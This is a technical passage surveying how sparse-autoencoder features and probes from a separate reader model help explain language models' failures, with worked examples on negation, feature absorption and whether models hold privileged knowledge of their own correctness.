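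In Tulu-3's data, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX, a notation for formulas, correlated with a feature for hope. Reading the pairs showed that responses to mathematics prompts often contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's builders had requested in their formatting instructions to the model that generated it. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one. This is consistent with an earlier check with planted associations. The features recovered Croatian text full of emojis even when it made up 0.1% of a collection, while at rates of up to 1% the language model detected it in at most 2 of 10 batches.

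Up to this point, the finding was about training data. To see whether Tulu-3 had picked up the habit, Jiang and colleagues compared parts of the dataset and drew up a list of five prompt properties that might trigger the phrase. They then had a language model write new problems that varied in:

- subject (mathematics or coding)
- level (grade school or undergraduate)
- whether the problem used LaTeX
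- layout (several parts, a single part, or a single part with information in a list)
- characters (named, unnamed or none)

Tulu-3 used the phrase on the new problems, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never did. Tulu-3 also used the phrase on undergraduate coding problems that had several parts and a character, and used it less on problems with a single part and no character. It had apparently learned to connect the phrase with a problem's layout and story as well as with mathematics.

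The experiment does not separate all five properties. None of the coding problems used LaTeX and all of the undergraduate mathematics problems did, so only the grade-school mathematics problems can show the effect of LaTeX alone.

None of this required Tulu-3's activations. The researchers used the reader model's features to choose which properties to test, then tested them with new prompts. Because they varied the prompts themselves, the results are causal evidence of how Tulu-3's inputs affect its outputs, but they don't show how Tulu-3 computes those outputs.

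### Comparing failed and correct prompts

"I hope it is correct" is a quirk and not an error, but the same steps apply to wrong answers. The analyst puts the failed prompts in set $A$ and the correct ones in set $B$. Here is an imaginary result for 1,000 prompts, 300 of which the tested model failed:

| Feature | Present in failed prompts | Present in correct prompts | Difference in frequency | Failure rate when present |
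|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 90 (30%) | 70 (10%) | 20 points | 56% |
| Question marks | 270 (90%) | 560 (80%) | 10 points | 33% |
| Roman numerals | 6 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 2 points | 100% |

The difference in frequency favours common properties. Question marks rank well above Roman numerals, although a prompt with a question mark is barely more likely to fail than average. Roman numerals would fall below the 3-point cut-off. But their link to failure may be a coincidence. At a failure rate of 30%, six prompts would all fail about 0.07% of the time, which is unlikely for any one feature but likely to happen somewhere among tens of thousands.

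*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* presents a method that tests every feature and limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. Its examples come from economics, such as finding what a treatment group writes about more often than a control group. Failed and correct prompts could replace the two groups. Allowing a few false discoveries makes it easier to detect real differences, and the researcher can use new prompts to rule out the false ones later. The method can work with a few hundred documents because the SAE already exists.

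Difficulty is a bigger problem, as it is for the scores in Competency Gaps. Features that are common in hard benchmarks will rank high whether or not they are related to the failures. The Grok-4 comparison avoided this because all ten models answered the same prompts. A failure search can do something similar by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing the failed ones with the correct ones. This keeps the prompt constant, but it can only find properties of responses.

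### Reading the prompt or the response

A prompt exists before the tested model responds, so its properties could be among the causes of a failure. But a feature that is more common in failed responses may just describe the failure itself, since the response contains the failure.

For example, Goodfire's dictionary has a feature for a model stuck in a repetitive loop. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text with this problem, ordinary text embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE features returned one that repeated itself. If this feature were common in a model's failed responses, the analyst would learn that the model fails by repeating itself. The analyst would not learn which prompts set off the repetition, and explaining the failure by the loop would be circular, because the loop is the failure.

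A separate model's features are still useful for sorting failures into kinds. Loops, unnecessary refusals and arithmetic slips probably have different triggers, which could be hidden if the failures are analyzed together. The analyst can then look for prompt features that correlate with each kind, much as mathematics and lists in prompts correlated with hope in responses.

What the reader can represent also depends on whether it processes the response alone or together with the prompt. Kempf and colleagues modified Jiang and colleagues' procedure to include the prompt. If the prompt is "What is 2 + 3?" and the response is "4", a reader that processes both could in principle represent the answer as wrong, while a reader that processes only the response has no question to check it against. Information in the reader flows only forward through the text, so adding the response does not change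 the reader's activations on the prompt. The analyst can therefore process both together and pool the activations from each part separately.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and used a 27B Gemma model as the reader for the transcripts. They counted features only on text the player had written, leaving out its instructions, game updates and tool call results. The features that changed over training included ones for switching languages mid-conversation and posing as Napoleon.

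They also tested whether knowing a hypothesis helped language-model judges tell early transcripts from late ones. It did for 9 of 20 hypotheses from single features and 26 of 29 from groups of related features, compared with 3 of 14 from a language model's summaries. But in user studies, they found that features that seem interesting and helpful can hinder people who rely on them.

Features of responses can also be superficial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features chosen because they separate reasoning from other text, and concludes that many respond to recurring wording rather than to reasoning. If wrong solutions contain the word "wait" more often, a feature for "wait" will separate them from correct ones without identifying any mistake.

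A reader model's features carry a lot of information about text that other models wrote. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the features of Gemma 2 2B to distinguish human text from the output of 41 language models. On one test set unlike the training data, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the same Gemma model fine-tuned for the task. The fine-tuned model did better on data similar to the training data, with 0.998 against 0.971. Researchers also train probes on a reader model's undecomposed activations to detect another model's hallucinations.

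### Predicting failures from text embeddings

HypotheSAEs, the method that Movva and colleagues used on headlines and speeches, works with text embeddings. An embedding model turns each document into a single vector, so there is nothing to pool over tokens. As *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* describes the method, it trains an SAE on these vectors and then uses a sparse regression, the lasso, to choose the features that best predict a target:

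$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \ell(y, Z\beta) + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The matrix $Z$ holds every document's feature activations, $y$ is the target, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. The last term pushes most of the weights in $\beta$ to zero. A language model then labels the chosen features. Dugan and colleagues describe one such feature, for mentions of surprise or shock, that predicted more engagement with news headlines. In a search for failures, $y$ would be the failure marks.

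The lasso fits all features together, while a ranking by frequency scores them one at a time. If three features all respond to repeated phrases, a ranking may list all three, but the lasso tends to keep one. However, a single vector per document cannot show which words activated a feature, and it may lose details. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict their token-level features from text embeddings and found some well-defined ones hard to recover, including those for web addresses and command-line options. HypotheSAEs could therefore be a poor choice for explaining a model's failures on prompts with a particular command-line option.

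### Controlling for known differences between prompts

The lasso does not correct for difficulty either. Suppose a model fails 60% of 500 hard prompts and 10% of 500 easy ones. Suppose also that a LaTeX feature appears in 80% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones, but is unrelated to failure within each group. The feature will still appear in 70% of the failed prompts and 32% of the correct ones.

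*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* extends HypotheSAEs to handle such cases. The researcher names a variable to control for, such as difficulty, and the method subtracts each group's average from the features and from the target before running the lasso:

$$\tilde{z}_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar{z}_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g_i)}$$

Here, $g_i$ is the group that document $i$ belongs to and $m$ is a feature. In the example, the link between LaTeX and failure disappears because it existed only between the groups. The method also gives documents from small groups more weight, so a large group doesn't hide a pattern in a small one.

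Subtracting averages works only if a property affects failures in the same direction in every group. If numbered lists make failures more likely in mathematics and less likely in coding, the two effects can cancel out. For such cases, the paper adds products of features and group variables to the regression, so a feature can have a different weight in each group.

In tests on summaries of US congressional bills with known differences, each version helped in the situation it was designed for. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely the hypotheses matched the true differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, the version that subtracts averages scored 0.73 and the ordinary lasso 0.39. When the differences changed direction between two periods, the version with products scored 0.60 and the ordinary lasso 0.48. Neither version improved significantly on the lasso in the other's situation,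 so the analyst needs some idea of which problem to expect. Giving a language model the group labels along with sample texts worked much worse than the lasso.

The evidence from real data is more limited. Experts in politics and education rated the hypotheses that one of the two methods had produced but not the other. Those from the version that subtracts averages received 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary lasso, but there were only five hypotheses from each method.

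Besides prompt length, a failure search could control for the benchmark a prompt comes from and for its difficulty, estimated from other models' results. The method works on groups, so the analyst has to divide length and difficulty into bands, and very narrow bands leave too few prompts to compare. It also cannot correct for a variable the analyst hasn't specified.

### Adding the tested models' word probabilities

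All of these methods build the features without any information about performance, which comes in only when the analyst ranks or selects them. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, put performance into the SAE's input. Their aim is to find the contexts in which one of two language models predicts text better than the other. For each word $w$ in a text, the input is

$$x_w = \big(\mathbf{e}_w,\; p^{(1)}_w,\; p^{(2)}_w\big), \qquad 768 + 1 + 1 = 770 \text{ numbers}$$

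The SAE's input for each word has 770 numbers. The vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ supplies 768 of them, taken from the last layer of the reader, a model called Longformer, and averaged over the word's tokens. The other two are the probabilities that the two compared models assign to the word, given the text before it. An SAE could rebuild the input quite well while ignoring these two numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they account for 70% of the input's magnitude.

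The SAE has 3,000 features, with an average of 50 active per word. For each feature, the method collects the words that activate it most, up to 50. It keeps the feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the groups of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels by hand.

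The study compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. The 13B models were better than the 7B models at unusual styles, such as archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text much worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9 (lower is better), but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had nearly equal perplexity, but comparing them produced more features than any other comparison, which suggests that an overall score can hide many specific strengths and weaknesses.

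Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether the features predict what the models write. They picked eight features tied to specific strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", and used them to predict which of the two 13B models would produce each string more often. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight predictions were correct. This is a fair test of a few simple features, but it doesn't cover the more interesting ones about style and grammar.

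Unlike the dictionaries of the other reader methods, BehaviorBox's dictionary depends on the results it is supposed to explain, and its features come from the same text that trained the SAE. Some features may reflect chance patterns in that text, so testing on new text is even more important here. A low probability is also not the same as a failure, since a model may assign "to-morrow" a low probability and still answer every question about a Victorian novel correctly.

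## Can a model fail because of a property it does not represent?

A model fails when its output differs from the correct answer, and the model determines only the output. A property of the prompt could therefore change the correct answer without affecting the model. A search through the model's own features might miss such a property, while a reader that responds to it could find it. This is a good argument for using a reader, but it assumes that the property doesn't affect the model, which is false for negation, even though negation at first looks like an ideal example.

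### Two ways to get an answer wrong

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, divide the errors of neural networks into two kinds. A network can be too sensitive, so that an irrelevant change to the input changes its output, or too invariant, so that a relevant change does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds with a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, a function that gives each input its correct label. In simplified form:

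$$\text{excess sensitivity:}\quad f(x^*) \ne f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

$$\text{excess invariance:}\quad f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \mathcal{O}(x)$$

Training a classifier to ignore small changes to its input can make it miss changes that alter the correct answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained this way still labelled it 3. Another classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change up to a certain size could alter its output. When researchers altered images by hand within that limit, it agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time.

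Qwen3-4B solved the puzzle less often once its characters were named Omar and Mahmoud. If the names caused the drop, this is a case of excess sensitivity, because the output changed while the correct answer stayed the same. For such failures, the tested model's activations must contain a trace of the cause. A transformer computes its output probabilities from the activations at any given layer across all tokens, so if two prompts lead to different probabilities, their activations must differ at every layer on at least one token. There is no such guarantee for a reader, because it may respond in almost the same way to both prompts.

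In a failure of excess invariance, the model gives the same output for inputs that should get different outputs, so nothing inside the model has to differ between those inputs. This is an argument from how transformers work, not an experimental finding.

### A hundred pairs of questions

Suppose a test consists of 100 pairs of two-option questions. One question in each pair is plain ("Which of these is a mammal, a whale or a shark?"). The other is negated ("Which of these is not a mammal, a whale or a shark?"), which reverses the correct option. The model gives the same answer to both questions in every pair. It gets 90 of the plain questions right, and therefore only 10 of the negated ones.

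Take any of the model's own features that is equally active on both questions in each pair. Let $a_p$ be its activation on pair $p$, and let $s_p$ be 1 if the model gets the plain question right and 0 if it does not. The result on the negated question is then $1 - s_p$, and the activation-weighted score from Competency Gaps is

$$\frac{\sum_p \big[a_p s_p + a_p (1 - s_p)\big]}{\sum_p 2a_p} = \frac{\sum_p a_p}{2\sum_p a_p} = 0.50$$

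The feature scores exactly 0.50, whatever it responds to. Even a feature active only on the ten pairs where the model gets the plain question wrong would score 0.50, because the model gets the negated versions of those questions right by accident. Comparing failed prompts with correct ones doesn't help either, because each pair contributes one question to each set, so every such feature is equally common in both.

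Now suppose a reader has a feature for negation that is equally active on all the negated questions and inactive on the plain ones. Its score is 0.10, while accuracy on the questions where it is inactive is 0.90. The problem would be visible in the reader's features but not in the model's own.

This is also an argument about an imaginary model, but current models behave somewhat like it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted negations such as "not" and "never" into questions from six benchmarks. When models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

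### Is the negation missing from the activations?

The calculation assumes that the model's features are equally active on both questions. The identical answers don't show this, because different activations can produce the same answer.

The activations certainly differ at the start, because "not" is a token with its own vector. They almost certainly differ later too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a standard transformer starts from random weights, two different prompts give different activations on the last token with probability one, and that this remains true after ordinary training. The paper also reports a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, in which no two prompts had identical activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer and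 0.620 at the last.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output probabilities. If the extension holds, even the model in the example would assign slightly different probabilities to the two options when the input contains "not". Both results assume that activations are exact real numbers, which computers only approximate.

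A difference could still be tiny and have nothing to do with negation itself. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right continuation above the wrong one on 95.2% of the plain prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Yet by layer 4, a simple classifier could identify almost perfectly whether a phrase was negated, using the model's activations on the last token of the phrase, such as "amphibian". The model had therefore already carried the information from "not" to that token.

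Adding the negation also shifted Llama's output preference towards the right answer for the negated prompt in 97.4% of pairs, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues attribute this shortfall to later attention layers that favour words commonly associated with the phrase, and found that disabling those layers raised accuracy.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads move information between tokens, and one head in this model normally gives 36% to 38% of its attention to words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". With negation, this share fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer and to 17.2% when it wrongly repeated the original one. Negation had an effect in both cases, but a weaker one in the failures.

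So the score of 0.50 does not follow for these models. If an SAE for the tested model has a feature that is equally active on every negated question and inactive on the plain ones, that feature will also score 0.10, and the reader has no advantage. Whether the SAE has such a feature depends partly on its layer. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama's middle layers tend to turn a negated concept into a specific alternative. For example, attention outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Zhou and colleagues found such words for more than 80% of their examples, most often at layer 14. An SAE at a later layer could therefore represent the negated questions through features for solids, America and other topics. Each of these features would cover only a few failures, and none would be labeled as negation. But this may not happen in every model. At layer 22 of Gemma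 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negations the model processed successfully shifted the last token's activations in a similar direction across very different questions.

Token position also matters. The activations on the tokens before "not" are the same for both questions. Averaging over all tokens includes the later ones, but it also breaks the exact tie simply because the questions differ in length. If the plain question has 20 tokens and the negated one has 21, a feature with the same total activation on every question has a slightly lower mean on the negated ones and scores 0.51.

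The SAE's dictionary can also be the problem. Zhou and colleagues inspected roughly 50 SAE features for each of about 20 prompts, looking for ones that promoted the right kind of answer. They found interpretable ones for only eight prompts. On the others, the features had no clear meaning, or the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the entire effect the researchers were trying to explain.

### Four kinds of absence

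If a failure search finds no feature for a property, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Reason | Can a probe find the property in the tested model? | What the model's own features show |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the property | No | Nothing |
| The model has it but does not use it | Yes | Possibly a feature that goes with failure |
| The SAE lacks it | Yes | Nothing, or only indirect signs |
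| The SAE splits or absorbs it | Yes | Several features that each cover a part |

CLIP is a model that matches images with captions, and many chatbots have used its image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically but a second model, DINOv2, encoded quite differently. The paper tested people and chatbots on 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, but most of the chatbots did worse than random guessing. CLIP seemed not to encode the details needed to answer the questions.

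*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) showed that the information was often present in CLIP's image encoder. On another benchmark, CLIP matched both images in a left/right pair to the correct captions only 1.9% of the time, when chance was 25%. LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder without retraining it, scored 93.2%. CLIP relies on a single summary vector for each image, whereas LLaVA uses 576 vectors for individual patches. A version of LLaVA trained with only the summary vector scored 8.7%, against 68.9% for a comparable version with the patches. An analyst who looked only at the summary vector would have wrongly concluded that the encoder had no information about left and right. LLaVA's advantage was smaller on the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, where it got 36% of pairs right and CLIP got 14%, so the encoder may lack some details.

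An SAE can miss a property that the model represents. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, so they had learned the rules. SAEs that kept only the $k$ largest activations found features for parts of speech and for the depth of nested brackets, but SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation consistently failed to find interpretable features. When SAEs find a property under one training setting and miss it under another, the model represents the property and the second SAE failed to recover it. These models had only two layers, and training settings may have a smaller effect on the SAEs of large language models.

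A property can also be spread over several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption*. One SAE feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction.

This feature absorption results from how SAEs are trained. Every active feature adds to the sparsity penalty, and "short" always starts with S. The SAE can therefore use one fewer active feature by storing both facts in the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general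 feature into the more specific one. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption can distort the score of a feature that looks accurate. Suppose a general negation feature is inactive on "cannot" because another feature covers that word. Of 100 negated prompts, 60 contain "not", and the model gets 24 of those right. The other 40 contain "cannot", and the model fails all of them. If the general feature is equally active on every "not", it scores 24/60 = 0.40, even though accuracy on all negated prompts is 24/100 = 0.24.

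Ordinary splitting is less harmful. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which an analyst can easily combine. Combining features is harder when a property varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures and colours form smooth, often curved shapes. SAEs tend to cover these shapes with many features, each active on part of the range and often overlapping with others. If a model made more mistakes as the temperatures in the prompts rose, an analyst would see the trend only after finding these features and putting them in order. Bhalla and colleagues propose finding such groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

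### Blind spots in both models

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that concepts absent from the tested model are "by construction invisible" to Competency Gaps. The method also misses any concepts absent from the SAE's dictionary. Both limits follow from the method's design, and the researchers did not test them with a concept known to be absent.

The method is attractive because it finds gaps through the model's own features, but this also causes its first limit. Those features only reflect what the model represents, so the method cannot find a gap that is itself a missing representation.

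Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) showed in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* that a second model can help find failures of this kind, using text embeddings instead of SAE features. They searched collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP's text encoder treated as nearly identical but another text model, DistilRoBERTa, treated as different. GPT-4 sorted these pairs into 14 general kinds of failure, including negation, and wrote new pairs for each kind. Image generators made mistakes on 80% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Without the pairs from the search, language models could name only 2 of the 14 kinds. However, CLIP's embeddings of the paired sentences were only nearly identical, so its text encoder may have kept information that the image generators did not use, as with left and right in images.

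The reader also has blind spots. Its SAE can lack or absorb features just as easily, and models that learn from similar text may have similar gaps. A result from Tramèr and colleagues suggests that a reader without blind spots would have to be able to solve the task. They consider a measure of distance that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different ones. With such a measure, one could answer every question correctly by copying the answer of the nearest solved example. Applying this to readers is an extrapolation, but the same logic holds. If the distances between a reader's activations always reflected changes in the correct answer, those activations would be enough to solve the task.

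In practice, a reader needs much less to be useful. To expose the failures in the hundred pairs, it only needs a feature for the word "not", even if it answers negated questions as badly as the tested model. DistilRoBERTa helped reveal CLIP's problem even though it descends from BERT, which earlier research had found to handle negation poorly. A reader is less likely to help when the relevant property is hard to compute, such as whether a large number is prime.

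Sometimes a model fails because of a change outside the prompt. If a country elects a new prime minister, the question "Who is the prime minister?" has a different correct answer. A model that still gives the old name fails through excess invariance, but the prompt produces the same activations before and after the election, both in the tested model and in any other model that reads it.

### What would show that a concept is absent?

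A useful definition of when a property is absent from a model's activations has to limit how much work the analyst may do to extract it. Without that limit, almost nothing in a prompt is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovered the exact text of all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, and they conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. By this standard, a model that has just processed "Is 1,000,003 prime?" contains the answer, because someone could recover the number and check. But few people would say that a model that answers "no" to every such question represents primality.

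The tests below are a proposal based on this reasoning, not an established procedure. The first test checks whether the model's output responds to the property at all. The analyst takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the property and compares the probabilities of the answers, not just the answers. If adding the property shifts the model's preference towards the correct answer in only about half of the pairs, the test shows no sign of a useful response. For negation, Llama's preference shifted towards the correct answer in 97.4% of pairs. This rules out the possibility that it does not represent negation, even though its accuracy of 50.5% looks like guessing.

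The next step is to train probes on every layer and token position and test them on new wordings. Two comparisons make a negative result more convincing:

- **The same probe on the model's input vectors.** A powerful probe may work out the property from the words alone. If it does no better on later layers, its success does not show that the model computed anything.
- **The same probe on a reader known to represent the property.** If the probe fails there too, the fault probably lies with the probe or its training data.

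Another test is to amplify the model's response. Yoon and colleagues did this to reduce Gemma 3 12B's negation failures. They computed the model's scores for possible next tokens, called logits, with and without the negation, and trained the model towards an exaggerated version of the difference:

$$\text{target} = \text{logits}_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,\big(\text{logits}_{\text{negated}} - \text{logits}_{\text{plain}}\big), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

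If the model did not respond to negation, the bracket would be zero and there would be nothing to amplify. After training, Gemma changed its answer on 96.6% of negated questions from the benchmark used in training, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of those from the other five benchmarks, up from 46.9%. Because the training target came from the model's own response, this is further evidence that Gemma already responded to negation before training, but too weakly.

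If all of these tests are negative, the analyst can say that no reasonable method found the property in the model, which is probably the strongest available evidence that the property is absent. But someone has to name a property before the analyst can test for it. A reader's features are most useful before then, because they can suggest which properties to test for.

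## Do a model's own activations predict its failures better than another model's?

Most of the evidence comes from probes on undecomposed activations, not from SAE features. Researchers train one probe on the tested model's activations and another on a different model's, then compare how well each predicts the tested model's failures. A probe scores each prompt but doesn't explain the score, so these studies show how well failures can be predicted, not why they happen.

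Features contain at most the information in the activations, so if a model's own activations predict its failures no better than another model's do, its features probably won't either. If its own activations do predict them better, its features still may not.

This inference isn't certain, because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and could make some information easier for a linear probe to use. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from this, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2 models, a sycophancy probe trained on SAE features was less accurate than one trained on undecomposed activations. The SAE probe was easier to interpret, though, because a few features had large weights and the rest had weights near zero.

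A direct comparison of a model's own features with a reader model's features would need careful matching. For studies that compare classifiers, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the model, layer, data split and tuning budget fixed. A comparison between two models can't keep the model or layer fixed, and the models' SAEs may also differ in quality.

### Earlier claims for and against

A model has *privileged knowledge* of its own correctness if its activations contain information that other models' activations lack about whether it will answer correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies from 2025 that bear on whether such knowledge exists, then presents a new experiment.

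Binder and colleagues (2025) reported that a model trained on its own behaviour predicted its own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though mostly in simple settings. In November 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to explain their own computations, such as what a feature encodes, explained them better than other models did. Two months earlier, however, Millicent Li and colleagues had argued that descriptions of activations often reflect what the describing model already knows, and can do well on benchmarks without any access to the activations.

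These three studies are about self-explanation and self-prediction in general. The 2025 results on wrong answers were mostly negative. Seo and colleagues (September 2025) traced much of the accuracy of correctness probes to superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues (October 2025) found that when a model recalls a wrong fact, its activations look the same as when it recalls a right one.

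Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned whole models as predictors instead of training probes. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own correctness on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little privileged knowledge. These two figures are weak evidence for that, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, and always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model.

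In the same study, a Qwen3 8B model predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890 when fine-tuned on the records of eight models, and 0.857 when fine-tuned only on Llama's record. Other models' successes and failures therefore help predict Llama's, as one would expect if models tend to fail on the same questions.

### Three models and five datasets

In April 2026, Ashuach and colleagues published an experiment that tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model also served as a reader for the other two, and a text-embedding model of similar size was another reader. Three of the datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) contain factual questions, while MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA normally comes with supporting documents, but the researchers left them out, so the models had to answer from memory.

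The probes used activations on the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, so they had no information about the response. Every probe predicted the same thing, whether the tested model would answer correctly. Ashuach and colleagues think of the activations $\mathbf{h}$ that a model $M$ computes for a question $q$ as having two parts:

$$\mathbf{h}(q; M) \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

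The public part contains properties of the question that any model could detect, such as its topic. The private part contains states specific to $M$, such as whether it recalled a fact, and only this part counts as privileged knowledge.

Public information that predicts failure can be as simple as prompt length, which a probe on another model reading the same prompt could use just as easily. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a model's activations on the last prompt token whether its first attempt at a coding task will work. Prompt length alone also predicted this better than chance, so the paper includes a version that removes the linear effect of length from every activation dimension.

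On the full test sets, Ashuach and colleagues found no general advantage in using a model's own activations to predict its correctness. For factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own activations did about as well as those of the best other model. Gemma's own activations did slightly better than any other model's, but they were also usually the best at predicting Llama's and Qwen's correctness. Gemma's advantage therefore seems to come from representing questions better in general rather than from self-knowledge. In mathematics, other models' activations matched the tested models' own throughout.

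### The agreement problem

Privileged knowledge could exist despite a tie on the full test sets. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Another model's activations can therefore predict quite well whether the tested model is right, even if they only contain information about that other model's own chances of being right.

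Here is an imaginary example with 1,000 questions, where each model is right on 700:

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model right | 600 | 100 |
| Tested model wrong | 100 | 200 |

Suppose the reader's activations perfectly predict whether the reader itself will be right, but contain no information about the tested model. If we use this signal to predict the tested model's correctness, it is right on 800 questions, or 80%. Its AUROC is 0.76, close to what the real probes scored on the factual datasets. But on the disagreement subset, the 200 questions that exactly one model gets right, its accuracy is 0%.

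Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all questions but evaluated them on the disagreement subset, where one model succeeds and the other fails. They did not train on that subset alone because a probe could have learned to predict success for the tested model whenever the other model's activations indicated that it would fail itself.

On factual questions, the tested models' own activations now had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC of a model's own activations minus that of the best reader, first on the full test set and then on the disagreement subset. It comes from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, both as a tested model and as a reader:

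| Tested model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017, +0.023 | +0.018, +0.034 | +0.021, +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002, +0.032 | 0.000, +0.018 | −0.012, +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005, +0.016 | −0.010, +0.015 | −0.007, +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014, 0.000 | −0.010, +0.022 | −0.006, +0.015 |

With the larger reader included, seven of the original nine advantages for a model's own activations remained significant. There was still no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, when each probe used its best layer, probes on the readers' activations outperformed probes on the three smaller models' own activations by 0.09 to 0.15, though each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

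Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own activations close about 5% of the gap between the best reader's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. This is different from a 5-point gain in AUROC, which would be larger than any gain in the table.

The probes' absolute performance can be calculated from the two measures together. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, so the best reader's AUROC must have been about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own activations about 0.53. For the three smaller models, the same calculation gives roughly 0.48 to 0.56 for the readers and 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own activations. These are averages over layers, and the best single layers did somewhat better. Still, neither source is much use for predicting which of two disagreeing models will be right.

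The test itself can also be biased against the reader's probe. During training, that probe can learn to treat signs of the reader's own success as signs of the tested model's success, because the two agree on 80% of questions. On the disagreement subset, those signs always predict the wrong outcome. The reader's probe could then do worse than the tested model's probe even if the tested model's activations contain only public information. Ashuach and colleagues address the objection that disagreement questions may simply be harder, arguing that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally. That argument doesn't address this bias, which affects only the reader's probe.

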